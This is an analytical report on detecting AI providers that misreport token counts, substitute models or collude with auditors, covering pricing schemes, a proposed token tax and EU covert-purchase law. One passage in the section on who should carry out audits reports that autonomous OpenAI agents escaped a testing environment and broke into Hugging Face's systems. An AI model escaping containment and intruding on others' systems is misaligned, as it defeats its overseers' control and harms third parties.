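Coordinated false reports are a worse problem for auditors that judge providers by comparing their reports. Suppose five providers run the same open model on the same request, the true count is 1,000 tokens, and the auditor fines anyone more than 5% away from the median. If three of them agree to report 1,100, the median is 1,100. Those three pass, and the auditor fines the two providers that honestly reported 1,000.

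The fine then enforces the agreement. A member that returns to honest counting becomes an outlier, so the auditor detects and punishes it, which a cartel normally has to do itself. Checking some hidden requests against the true count would break the agreement, as in the earlier example of two providers.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The best evidence on reforming corrupt audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

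Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the required samples cost around 40,000 rupees to take at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the samples.

To measure the false reporting, the researchers hired engineering colleges to sample the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. For particulates, a type of air pollution, the auditors reported 7% of ordinary plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

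The experiment covered 473 factories and assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
- The colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. The auditors knew the rate but not which readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

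False reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one.

The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than in the comparison group. The reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and was clearest for water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

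Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee without rechecks leaves room for side payments, and rechecks are a weak incentive if auditors still depend on the factory to rehire them.

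The results are better than the bribery condition would predict. The best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees ($350) more per audit than the worst-paid, while a factory caught polluting could lose its electricity supply. About a tenth of the factories had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. A factory at risk of closure could easily have offered an auditor more than $350. The auditors may have feared losing their certification, or factories may have found it hard to strike a secret deal with a stranger. An AI provider could find such a deal easier to make, since it might work with the same few audit firms for years and have far more money at stake.

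### A platform with its own auditor

In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) study the case where a company plants a colluding auditor among honest ones. Their system, AUDITOPUS, tests whether an AI model treats two groups of people equally. It doesn't check bills or model names.

Hospitals, employers and other organisations each query the model with private cases that they don't show one another. In each round, every auditor sends 300 queries and shares only four numbers: how many queries concerned each of two groups, and how many in each group received a positive decision. The combined numbers give an estimate of the gap between the groups' positive-decision rates, and the model passes if the gap is at most five percentage points. The private cases work like separate query lists, since no auditor can leak what another will ask.

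Honest auditors can't verify the numbers they receive, so a colluder can invent them. In one test, 20 honest auditors examined a model that flagged comments about Muslims as toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. One colluder brought the estimate within the passing range after about 80% of the rounds. Two colluders who didn't coordinate with each other did so after only a quarter of the rounds.

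AUDITOPUS compares each auditor only with its own past, because a hospital with unusual patients may honestly get unusual results, which makes the median of all auditors' results a poor defence. It measures how many standard deviations an auditor's new numbers fall from what its record predicts, caps this score at 8, and gives the numbers a weight of 1/(1 + score)². The weight is therefore 1/4 at a score of 1 and 1/81 at the cap. The attacker in the paper has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel the honest ones, which raises its score.

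The main tests used a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 colluders. Unfair models passed 97% of the audits without a defence, 24% with the median, and 3% with AUDITOPUS. All of AUDITOPUS's failures involved a model only slightly over the limit, with a gap of 6.3 points. With 19 colluders, that model passed 20% of the time, while models with gaps of 15 and 27 points never passed.

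Biswas and colleagues assume that someone vets the auditors, that colluders don't coordinate with one another, and that the platform can't single out audit queries. Their defence also relies on colluders being inconsistent, but they argue that a colluder who stayed consistent would lose the flexibility needed to cancel out the honest results.

A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that colluders may not need that flexibility. A colluder who invents nearly identical numbers in every round has a score close to 0 and keeps almost all its weight. Honest results vary by chance, so a typical honest auditor keeps only about a fifth of its weight. One such colluder therefore counts about as much as five honest auditors.

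Take the occupation model with a gap of 14.8 points, and suppose every auditor divides its queries evenly between the two groups. If the liar always reports a gap of 34.2 points in the opposite direction, the weighted average is

(4 × 14.8 − 34.2)/5 = 5.0 points,

which is just low enough to pass. The platform could tell the liar which gap to report, since it can measure its own model. A check for unnaturally regular numbers would be easy to add. But if the liars imitated ordinary random variation, five of them could produce the same result by each reporting that gap, without ever speaking to one another.

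### Rotation, back-checks and informers

Rotating auditors makes collusion harder to sustain, but an independent party needs to choose each replacement. Tirole argues that long relationships help people collude, which he uses to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants around. Gujarat's old system barred an audit firm from checking the same factory for more than three years in a row, but this didn't prevent the false reports. The factory still chose the next auditor, so audit firms could win business by being known as lenient.

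Rotating auditors also exposes the audits to more people. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of being corrupt. An agency that keeps one auditor for three years has a 10% chance of losing all three years of audits. If it changes auditors every quarter, it has a 72% chance of losing at least one quarter, though the average loss is still 10% of the quarters. Spreading the risk is worthwhile if the agency can recover from a bad quarter, for example by having each new auditor recheck some of the previous one's saved cases. New auditors should also create new accounts and prompts, since otherwise a departing auditor could still tell the provider which ones to look for.

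Back-checks are the most direct answer to bought verdicts, because they raise v in the bribery condition. To catch leaks, the second team needs fresh samples, like those the colleges in Gujarat took, because the first team's files will show honest answers and correct verdicts. For AI, this means buying some new answers through accounts that the first team has never seen. The second team can be corrupt too, but a provider that doesn't know who will do the rechecking has to bribe everyone who might.

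Rewards for informers are particularly useful against leaks, because a provider can't easily exploit a leaked list without telling its own staff. Someone has to add the list to the software that routes requests, and others may work out why some customers always get the better model. If the list is worth $2 million and ten people know about it, offering each of them a reward of more than $200,000 would force the provider to pay more for their silence than the list is worth. Loyalty and fear of retaliation would let the provider pay less, so informers need legal protection as well as money.

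Competition law uses the same idea against cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN reported a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members received smaller reductions or none. A similar rule could give immunity to the first provider or auditor that reveals a leak. It should not also pay the person who sold the list, or an auditor could sell it and then collect a reward for confessing.

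## Can pricing or competition replace audits?

Audits deter lying through the threat of a penalty. A customer can also change how it pays so that lying earns the provider less. If a payment rule reduces the gain g to zero in the condition p(d − f)F ≥ g, no penalty is needed. Some rules do this for one kind of lie, but they often leave another kind just as profitable or make it more so.

### Charging by the character

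*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report four tokens ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"), and the customer sees the same word. At $10 per million tokens, the false report doubles the price from $0.00002 to $0.00004.

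If the provider charges by the character, the split no longer affects the price. "Damascus" has eight characters, so at $2.50 per million characters it costs $0.00002 under either report.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that charging by the character is the only solution if the bill is a sum of fixed token prices. Every way of splitting "Damascus" into tokens must cost the same, because otherwise the provider would report the most expensive one. One of those splits is into eight single letters, so the price of any longer token must equal the combined price of its letters. A provider could still charge more for a Chinese character than for a Latin one. A flat price for the whole answer also removes the incentive to misreport the split, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't a sum of token prices.

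Pricing by the character is practical. Google Cloud's *legacy pricing* page includes a sample bill for its PaLM text model, based on 200-character questions and 400-character answers. Google later switched to pricing by the token, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*.

However, providers' costs still depend on tokens. When Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated the switch for a small Llama model with a 20% profit margin, the average margin stayed the same, but about 8% of answers lost money. These answers used unusually many tokens per character, as answers to non-English prompts often do. A provider might respond by giving worse service to customers who get such answers.

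Charging per character would also protect customers from a cost increase that an audit of token counts would not catch, because the counts are correct. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 splits text differently from Opus 4.6, so the same input can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens, and it kept the same price per token. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, measured a factor of 1.46 on one long text. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, compared real usage on the gateway OpenRouter and found that costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts.

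Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from substituting a cheaper model, because the price per character stays the same. It doesn't stop padding either. It also doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because customers can't count characters they can't see.

### Paying for hidden reasoning

Under a flat price per answer, a provider can't earn more by overstating how many reasoning tokens it used. But it now pays for every reasoning token itself, so it gains by having the model reason less. In the earlier o3 example, overstating the reasoning by a tenth earned about ten cents. Under a flat price, skipping a tenth of the reasoning could save up to that much.

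Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, study this trade-off for a company that sells AI answers and rents computing from a cloud provider. If the company pays rent by the hour and chooses how much computing to use, a flat price always gives it an incentive to use less. A price per token gives it an incentive to use more whenever the extra tokens bring in more revenue than they add in rent. Neither pricing rule is always better for society. If extra reasoning costs 4 cents and makes a correct answer five percentage points more likely, it is worthwhile only when a correct answer is worth more than 4/0.05 = 80 cents (ignoring delays and any change in the number of wrong answers).

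Charging per token can lead to too much reasoning even if every count is true. A second paper from the Damascus group, by Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, has an example in which the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents and the provider adds 25% to its costs:

| | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
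| Value to the customer | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Customer's gain after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |

The provider chooses more reasoning, which quadruples its profit and halves the customer's gain. Competition doesn't prevent this because the only rival in the example offers the customer at most 38 cents. Competition left the total value to customers and providers 16% below the best possible in a simulated market of nine small open models, but only about 0.6% below in a market of three reasoning models.

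The paper proposes an auction instead. Each provider bids a quality and a price, and a platform picks the bid whose quality exceeds its price by the most. The platform sets the payment so that the customer gains as much as the runner-up's bid offered. A provider's dominant strategy is to choose the amount of reasoning that creates the most value above its cost, and to bid that cost as its price.

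In the example, the provider switches to less reasoning and the total gain rises from $0.80 to $1.15. But the customer gets only the 50 cents that the runner-up offers, slightly less than before, and the provider keeps the other 65 cents. Customers did better in the simulations, gaining 29% in the nine-model market and 2.8% in the other. The auction replaces an audit of tokens with an audit of quality, because the platform still has to check that the winner delivers the quality it promised.

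### Paying for results

Customers could also pay for good answers, whichever model wrote them. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that simple versions of this idea fail when customers can leave at any time.

If a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives one payment whichever model it runs. In the paper's data from a benchmark for AI agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, at less than a third of the cost per attempt. Sonnet needs more attempts on average, but each success costs the provider only about 36% as much, so the provider gains by substituting Sonnet for Opus. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid.

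Velasevic and colleagues prove that the cheapest contract that works however the customer decides to leave is a kind of statistical test, which bases the payment on how likely the observed results would be under each model. The maximum payment has to be larger when the promised model costs more to run or the two models are harder to tell apart. The penalty in an audit depends on the same two things, through g and d. Even with this kind of contract, the customer therefore still needs enough evidence to distinguish the models.

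### Rewarding good service with later business

A customer with many requests could send more of them to whichever provider has served it best. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that, under a standard class of learning rules, self-interested providers can in some cases settle into an approximate equilibrium that leaves the customer almost nothing. But the paper also presents a rule under which every provider has a dominant strategy.

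Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, adapt that idea to AI providers. A customer with T requests announces the rules in advance and then goes through four phases:

1. **Exploration.** Each provider gets the same number of trial requests. The customer records the average value of its answers after subtracting the price.
2. **Exploitation.** The best provider gets most of the remaining requests, as long as its average value stays close to what the runner-up delivered in the trial.
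3. **First blind trust phase.** Each provider gets another batch of requests, which the customer doesn't check. The winner gets this batch only if it kept up its service in the second phase.
4. **Second blind trust phase.** Each provider gets more unchecked requests, and the number depends on how well it did in the trial.

Suppose three providers' honest service is worth 10, 8 and 5 cents per request to the customer, net of the price. The first provider wins but has to deliver only 8 cents of value. It can keep the difference by running a cheaper model or overstating its token counts. In the blind trust phases, every provider runs its cheapest model and bills for the longest possible answer. The customer accepts this in exchange for an honest trial. A provider that overstates its count by one token in the trial earns the price of that token but loses later business worth twice as much.

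The recommended strategy therefore includes lying, and it is only approximately dominant. Whatever its rivals do, a provider that departs from it can almost certainly gain no more than an amount proportional to T^(1−ε) log T, where ε is a number between 0 and ½ that the customer chooses. This amount shrinks towards zero as a share of T, but slowly. With a million requests, three providers and ε = 0.3, the shortfall that the second-phase formula allows in the winner's average value is at least 0.08, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1. With a billion requests, it would be at least about 0.015. The proof also assumes that a provider's more expensive models give the customer extra value that exceeds their extra cost.

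If all providers follow the recommended strategy, the customer's average gain approaches the second-best value, which is 8 cents in the example. Cao and colleagues prove that no approximately incentive-compatible mechanism can guarantee the customer that value plus any fixed share of the gap between the second-best and best values. This is because the best provider can always pretend to be only slightly better than the runner-up, so the customer must promise it more business for each improvement in service. In some markets, these promises would add up to more than T requests.

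The simulations used three providers with three models each, a million requests and a type of mathematical problem that a computer can score. The provider with the best model tried six strategies, and the recommended one earned it the most on average. Under the mechanism, the customer gained about 611,000 units from that provider, roughly three quarters of the 808,000 it would have gained if the provider had been honest throughout.

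### What the customer must be able to observe

The mechanism requires the customer to know only the bill and, soon after delivery, the value of each answer, not which model ran or how many tokens it really used. Judging the value that quickly is easy for a mathematical problem with an automatic score, but hard for legal advice whose mistakes may take months to appear.

An audit has almost the opposite requirements. The auditor needs the truth about only a small share of requests and doesn't have to judge whether any answer was useful, but must hide those requests and be able to impose a penalty. The trial in Cao and colleagues' mechanism, by contrast, can be completely open, because the customer also measures the winner's service afterward.

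Both approaches depend on the customer keeping its promise to send thousands of requests, at the end, to providers it expects will cheat. The customer would save money by breaking that promise, but Cao and colleagues assume that it doesn't.

They also assume that providers don't collude. In the example, the runner-up could deliberately deliver only 5 cents of value in the trial. The winner would then gain another 3 cents per request, or about $26,000 over 870,000 requests, and could share that money with the runner-up.

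The mechanism protects only the customer's own gain. It does not help a researcher who needs to know which model produced a result or a tax office that needs a true token count.

### When true reports still lead to unfair payments

Some proposals would pay authors according to how much their work influenced an AI model's answers. An independent company would estimate this influence, a process called attribution, and divide the money. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested two attribution methods, TRAK and LoGra, in the workshop paper *FU-AUTHOR*. In their setup, the independent company has the authors' real texts and the exact model that customers use. The AI company controls only how it trains the model and falsifies nothing.

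The experiment used a small model trained on 20 books. Five were free to use, and the other 15 had authors who were entitled to payment. At first, those authors received 72 cents of every dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on those 15 books and made it partly unlearn the free ones. The authors' share fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra.

This is probably because both methods measure how much the model would change if it trained on a text again. Text that the model has already learned well would change it less, so extra training on an author's book can lower that author's score. Extra training without the unlearning reduced the authors' share by 9.1% and 6.9%.

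It's less clear that the company kept the full value of the books. An AI judge matched the model's writing to the right book in 82% of cases, up from 67%. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next character in the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%. The model had only about 11 million parameters, and Keating and colleagues don't claim that every attribution scheme has this flaw.

Penalizing false reports would not help here because there are none, so the payment rule has to change. A fixed fee for every book used in training would remove this incentive, but the company would then have to report which books it had used, and someone would have to check that report.

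### When audits are still necessary

A payment rule can replace audits when it depends only on something the customer can verify, such as the number of visible characters. Competition can replace audits if the providers don't collude and the customer can judge the answers, has a great many requests and doesn't care which model wrote the answers. Audits are still necessary when the customer can't see what it is paying for, or when someone else relies on the report.

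Even then, a better payment rule can make audits cheaper. In the example with 3,000 audits in a billion requests, reducing the gain from a lie from $0.002 to $0.0005 would lower the necessary penalty from $741 to $185. The auditor could instead keep the $741 penalty and run only 750 audits. This works only if the new rule doesn't make some other lie more profitable, as a flat price does when it rewards a provider for cutting back on reasoning.

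Competition can also make lying more tempting. Artola Velasco and colleagues describe a new provider that advertises a lower price per token than its rival and makes up the difference by overstating its token counts. If it charges 20% less per token and reports 25% more tokens, it earns the same amount per answer and attracts customers who compare only advertised prices. Price competition also reduces the profit from honest service, so the threat of losing future business deters lying less. Auditing the counts would let customers compare true prices, so a provider could attract them only by actually charging less.

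## What powers and institutions would hidden audits need?

A customer who distrusts a provider can test it and switch to another. A tax office buys nothing from the provider and has to collect money from it, so it needs legal powers. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues proposed in 2026 shows which powers. The proposal is mainly a call for research and leaves several parts of the design open.

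### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI providers, set as a percentage of what customers pay for tokens, to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI took over paid work. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, so a provider would gain nothing by moving its servers to a tax haven. Small AI companies would be exempt. Sales between businesses would also be exempt, because the tax falls only on final consumption.

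The o3 answer described earlier cost about $1.05, so the tax on it would be 10.5 cents. A provider that leaves the sale out of its tax return keeps all of that tax, and one that declares half the tokens keeps half. Because of the rules on who pays, a provider could also profit while reporting an accurate token count, by recording a consumer's purchase as a business sale or a sale in Greece as one in a country without the tax.

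### Three stages of checking

Irwin and colleagues would assign the first check to compute providers, the cloud companies that rent computers to AI companies. Cloud companies already record how much computing each client uses and for what kind of work. They would also log token counts, which the tax office would compare with the AI company's declaration. Some AI companies own their data centres, and Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on them, so these companies would be checking themselves.

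If the first stage can't settle the token count, the tax office would charge by a norm, an official estimate of the tokens an average request to that kind of model uses. The idea comes from Norway. The norm would apply only when a provider's declared average fell below some threshold, such as 80% of the norm. If the norm were 2,000 tokens and a provider declared 500, the office would charge for 2,000 tokens per request. A provider with a true average of 2,000 could still declare 1,600 and save a fifth of the tax, while an honest provider whose customers ask short questions might have to pay for tokens it never sold. The norm limits how much a provider can save by understating tokens, but the office still needs the right number of requests and the right model, so the provider has more reason to lie about those.

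In the third stage, white-box inspection, the company must show outside auditors how its model produced the answers. Irwin and colleagues intend this as a backstop because companies guard the information closely. But they also describe the first two stages as unsolved research problems, so for now only the third would work.

### What a hidden purchase could show

Hidden purchases suit this tax unusually well, although they aren't one of the three stages. An official poses as an ordinary consumer, buys an answer, keeps the invoice and later looks for the sale in the provider's tax records. Because the tax is a share of the bill, the invoice shows the correct amount, and the official doesn't need to know which model ran or whether the reasoning tokens were real. If the sale is missing, or appears with fewer tokens or under the wrong country, the declaration is false. The detection probability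 d is therefore close to 1, and false alarms should be rare.

This works only if the provider files a list of every sale, because one missing sale makes no visible difference to an annual total. The provider also has to seal the list before the official reveals any purchases, or it could add any it had left out.

With three audits per million sales and d = 1, the penalty for hiding a ten-and-a-half-cent tax would have to be at least

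F = $0.105 / 0.000003 = $35,000.

The tax office could afford to audit far more often than that. A billion such sales would bring in $105 million in tax. Buying a million answers would cost about $1.05 million, or 1% of that tax, and would reduce the necessary penalty to $105. Paying for a million purchases would be easier than finding convincing accounts to make them.

Hidden purchases can also help estimate total traffic. Suppose the provider declares 900 million sales, and 300 of the auditor's 3,000 purchases are missing from the list. If those purchases resemble ordinary sales, about 10% of all sales are missing, and the true total is about a billion. The random error in that 10% is about one percentage point either way. But the estimate leaves out any sale that was not open to the auditor. If the provider also handled two billion requests under private contracts and declared none of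 them, the auditor would get the same estimate.

### Use that no outsider can buy

Private deployments include negotiated contracts, an AI company's internal use of its own models, and open-weight models that businesses run on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues focus mostly on the last of these, where there is no API to buy from and no cloud company to keep logs. They suggest an international register of advanced AI chips, together with monitoring built into the hardware.

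It isn't clear that the tax should cover a business that runs an open model for its own work. The proposal treats such a business as a tax evader, yet it exempts sales between businesses because they aren't final consumption. Legislators would have to decide whether the tax applies before anyone could audit this use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks that a tax office would also face: checking the computing that companies declare, and confirming that they have no undeclared computing. Hidden requests help with the first. For the second, the paper's options include power meters in data centres, devices that intercept data passing between chips, interviews with staff, and whistleblower programmes. The options that rely on people need the least preparation, while much of the hardware still needs research. The paper deals only with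 thousands of chips running for months, so even if all its options were in place, they would miss a company with a few undeclared machines. Power use also tracks computing rather than tokens, and a large model needs more computing per token than a small one.

### Buying under a false name

Consumer authorities in the European Union already have the power to make covert purchases. Article 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* lets them make test purchases, "where necessary, under a cover identity", and test what they buy. The regulation is in force, and its current consolidated text dates from September 12, 2025.

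It covers breaches of EU consumer law that affect people across borders, and it defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession. An authority could probably use it to check whether a chatbot subscription delivers the advertised model. It wouldn't help a company that receives inflated API bills, because the company isn't a consumer under that definition. It also wouldn't help a tax office, because a token tax isn't a consumer law and would need its own version of Article 9.

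The power has also been hard to use online. In June 2024, the Dutch Ministry of Finance told the European Commission that payment rules were exposing its inspectors (*The power of authorities to use a cover identity*, 2024). Banks must send correct information about the payer with each transfer, so the seller can see who is buying. The ministry had considered gift cards, anonymous credit cards, employees' own bank accounts and hired buyers, but found no lasting solution. Commission officials had suggested giving inspectors fake passports or identity cards, which the ministry thought disproportionate and impractical.

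In *Letter from Ministry of Finance, Netherlands* (2024), the European Commission replied that anti-money-laundering rules don't prevent countries from making covert purchases. It didn't promise the exception the Dutch wanted, but said it could examine how the rules interact in a review due by June 2027. An auditor of AI providers would face the same problem of making covert purchases under these rules with every new account.

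Providers' terms of service are another obstacle, which Article 9 doesn't address. A provider that forbids false names or asks for an identity document could close an auditor's account for breaking its rules. A law on AI audits should exempt authorised auditors from such terms and provide them with identities that pass the checks. Private auditors are more exposed because Article 9 gives them no power of their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for good-faith auditing that follows established good practice.

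On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act and a new regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities. The Commission can currently coordinate national authorities but can't enforce consumer rules itself, as Xinhua reported in *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The package would let it investigate the largest cases directly and would require non-EU companies to appoint a legal representative in the EU. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. Hidden audits would benefit only if the final text keeps the power to buy under a cover identity.

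### Evaluations that the provider can see

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, according to the Commission's page *Article 92*. The office can do so to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a provider complies with the Act when the documents it has requested aren't enough. It can also appoint independent experts. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

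Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says these evaluations can include access to source code. But the office has to ask the provider for that access, so the provider knows it is under evaluation. Article 92 is therefore closer to the white-box stage of the token tax than to a hidden audit. It also applies to companies that provide models, so it would normally not cover a relay that only resells access, and the field tests described earlier found their mismatches at resellers.

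*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) discusses US AI laws and bills that mostly concern audits and reporting duties. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a false invoice wouldn't qualify. Some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies, but they would match Article 9 only if they let the auditor buy without identifying itself. How far American consumer agencies could go with their general powers is a separate question.

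### Evidence, fines and appeals

After a covert purchase, the auditor has to be able to demand records. Article 9 lets authorities require information from anyone who holds it, trace payments and search business premises. An authority could therefore demand information from a provider's bank or cloud company as well as from the provider. These powers don't help if the provider has already deleted the records, so the law also has to set how long providers must keep them.

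EU consumer law doesn't set fines by the deterrence formula. Article 9 requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and a court might find $35,000 disproportionate for hiding ten cents of tax, even if deterrence requires a fine that large because the auditor checks only one sale in 333,000. The November package would instead let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). This single capped penalty would have the weakness described earlier.

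Suppose a token tax borrowed the 6% cap, and a provider hid a whole year of taxable sales. It would save 10% of its revenue and pay a fine of at most 6%, so it would come out ahead even if the auditor was certain to catch it. If it also had to pay the missing tax, honesty would be at least as good when the chance of detection Q satisfied

6Q ≥ 10(1 − Q),

or Q ≥ 62.5%. On the open market this is easy to achieve. Even if the provider hid only one sale in a thousand, 3,000 covert purchases would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For private contracts, Q is close to zero unless someone else has records.

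Providers also need a way to challenge false alarms, especially in tests that check which model answered, because an undisclosed default instruction can make an honest service look dishonest. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

A good appeal process needn't weaken deterrence much. Take a test with d = 0.9 and f = 0.03, and suppose appeals overturn 90% of false alarms but also 5% of correct findings. Then d falls to 0.855 and f to 0.003. The necessary penalty rises by about 2%, while an honest provider's average loss from false alarms falls from 3.4% of the gain from lying to 0.35%. But a provider can't answer an accusation without seeing the evidence, so each appeal reveals an account the auditor was using and now has to retire.

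### Who should carry out the audits?

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Covert purchases and compulsory records, where the law allows | No commercial tie to the provider, but open to political pressure | Specialist staff, paid from public funds |
| Cloud company | Computing use of all its clients, including private deployments | Earns money from the provider, or is the provider | Low per check once it logs tokens |
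| Independent auditor | Ordinary purchases, plus whatever the provider agrees to show | Depends on who pays and who chooses | Professional fees |
| Customer association | Members' real accounts and invoices | Strong, but it takes the customers' side | Low, if members volunteer |

Of the four, only a public authority can compel a provider to hand over records, but it may face pressure from abroad. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and they suggest that groups of countries introduce a token tax together.

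Independent auditors without legal powers depend on the goodwill of the company they audit. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

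Access to a model's internals matters more for some audits than for others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. More queries and larger auditors helped most in measuring unequal treatment of two groups. Seeing the model's internal layers was decisive in detecting a developer that passed off the model's response to a different input as its real answer. This second task resembles model substitution, but the models audited in it were 1,500 small classifiers. A dishonest provider could also falsify the internal data.

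The way auditors are paid is the other weakness, as the Gujarat factories showed. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a non-profit body to oversee auditors under government-approved standards, with the power to revoke the accreditation of bad ones. Their proposal covers safety and security, but the same rules would suit billing audits.

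Unlike the other institutions, customer associations have members with genuine accounts, years of ordinary use and real invoices. They can't impose fines, but they can refer cases to bodies that can. BEUC's *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) reports that the European consumer group and its members have sent formal alerts to the authorities 11 times since 2020. The 2017 regulation also lets an authority instruct an outside body to gather evidence on its behalf, if national law allows.

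The most promising arrangement is probably for the authority to hold the legal powers, customers to supply accounts and invoices, an independent laboratory to run the tests, and cloud companies to supply totals. Involving all these parties would give more people a chance to leak, so each party should know only its own part of the audit.

### Honest receipts and misleading totals

Even if every receipt is true, a provider can choose which period a summary covers, which customers it includes, and how it defines what it counts. It might announce that 99% of requests went to the advertised model while counting only requests from paying subscribers, and an audit of individual requests would find nothing false.

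*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates choices like these. A company reports a percentage every six months for six years, and an auditor checks some of the 12 reports. The auditor raises an alarm if the reported figure differs from the true one by more than a statistical margin.

When the company knew the audit schedule, it exaggerated by five percentage points in the periods without an audit, reported honestly in the others, and escaped all five audit policies. When the auditor drew four dates at random and kept them secret, the company tried two simpler strategies instead, and the auditor caught both in all 30 runs.

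To study definitions, Burnat and Davidson let the company choose the most flattering of five estimates each time, which raised its figures by about 4.5 points on average. An auditor that checked every third report usually noticed within a few periods, but took longer when it used a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

Coverage was harder to police. When the company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the auditor's margin of error widened from about 3 points to almost 10, so a five-point exaggeration passed every time under the three policies that set only the audit dates. Auditing more often wouldn't have helped. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the small sample at the first audit, although that rule would also flag an honest company with few customers.

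The companies in these simulations follow fixed scripts and earn nothing from lying, so the results can't show which tactic a real provider would choose. They do suggest that a token tax law should settle the tax period, the definition of a taxable token and the list of products covered in advance. The law should also require the declared total to equal the sum of the itemised sales. A provider that left out a group of customers would then have to leave out their receipts too, and a covert purchase or a customer's invoice could expose the omission.
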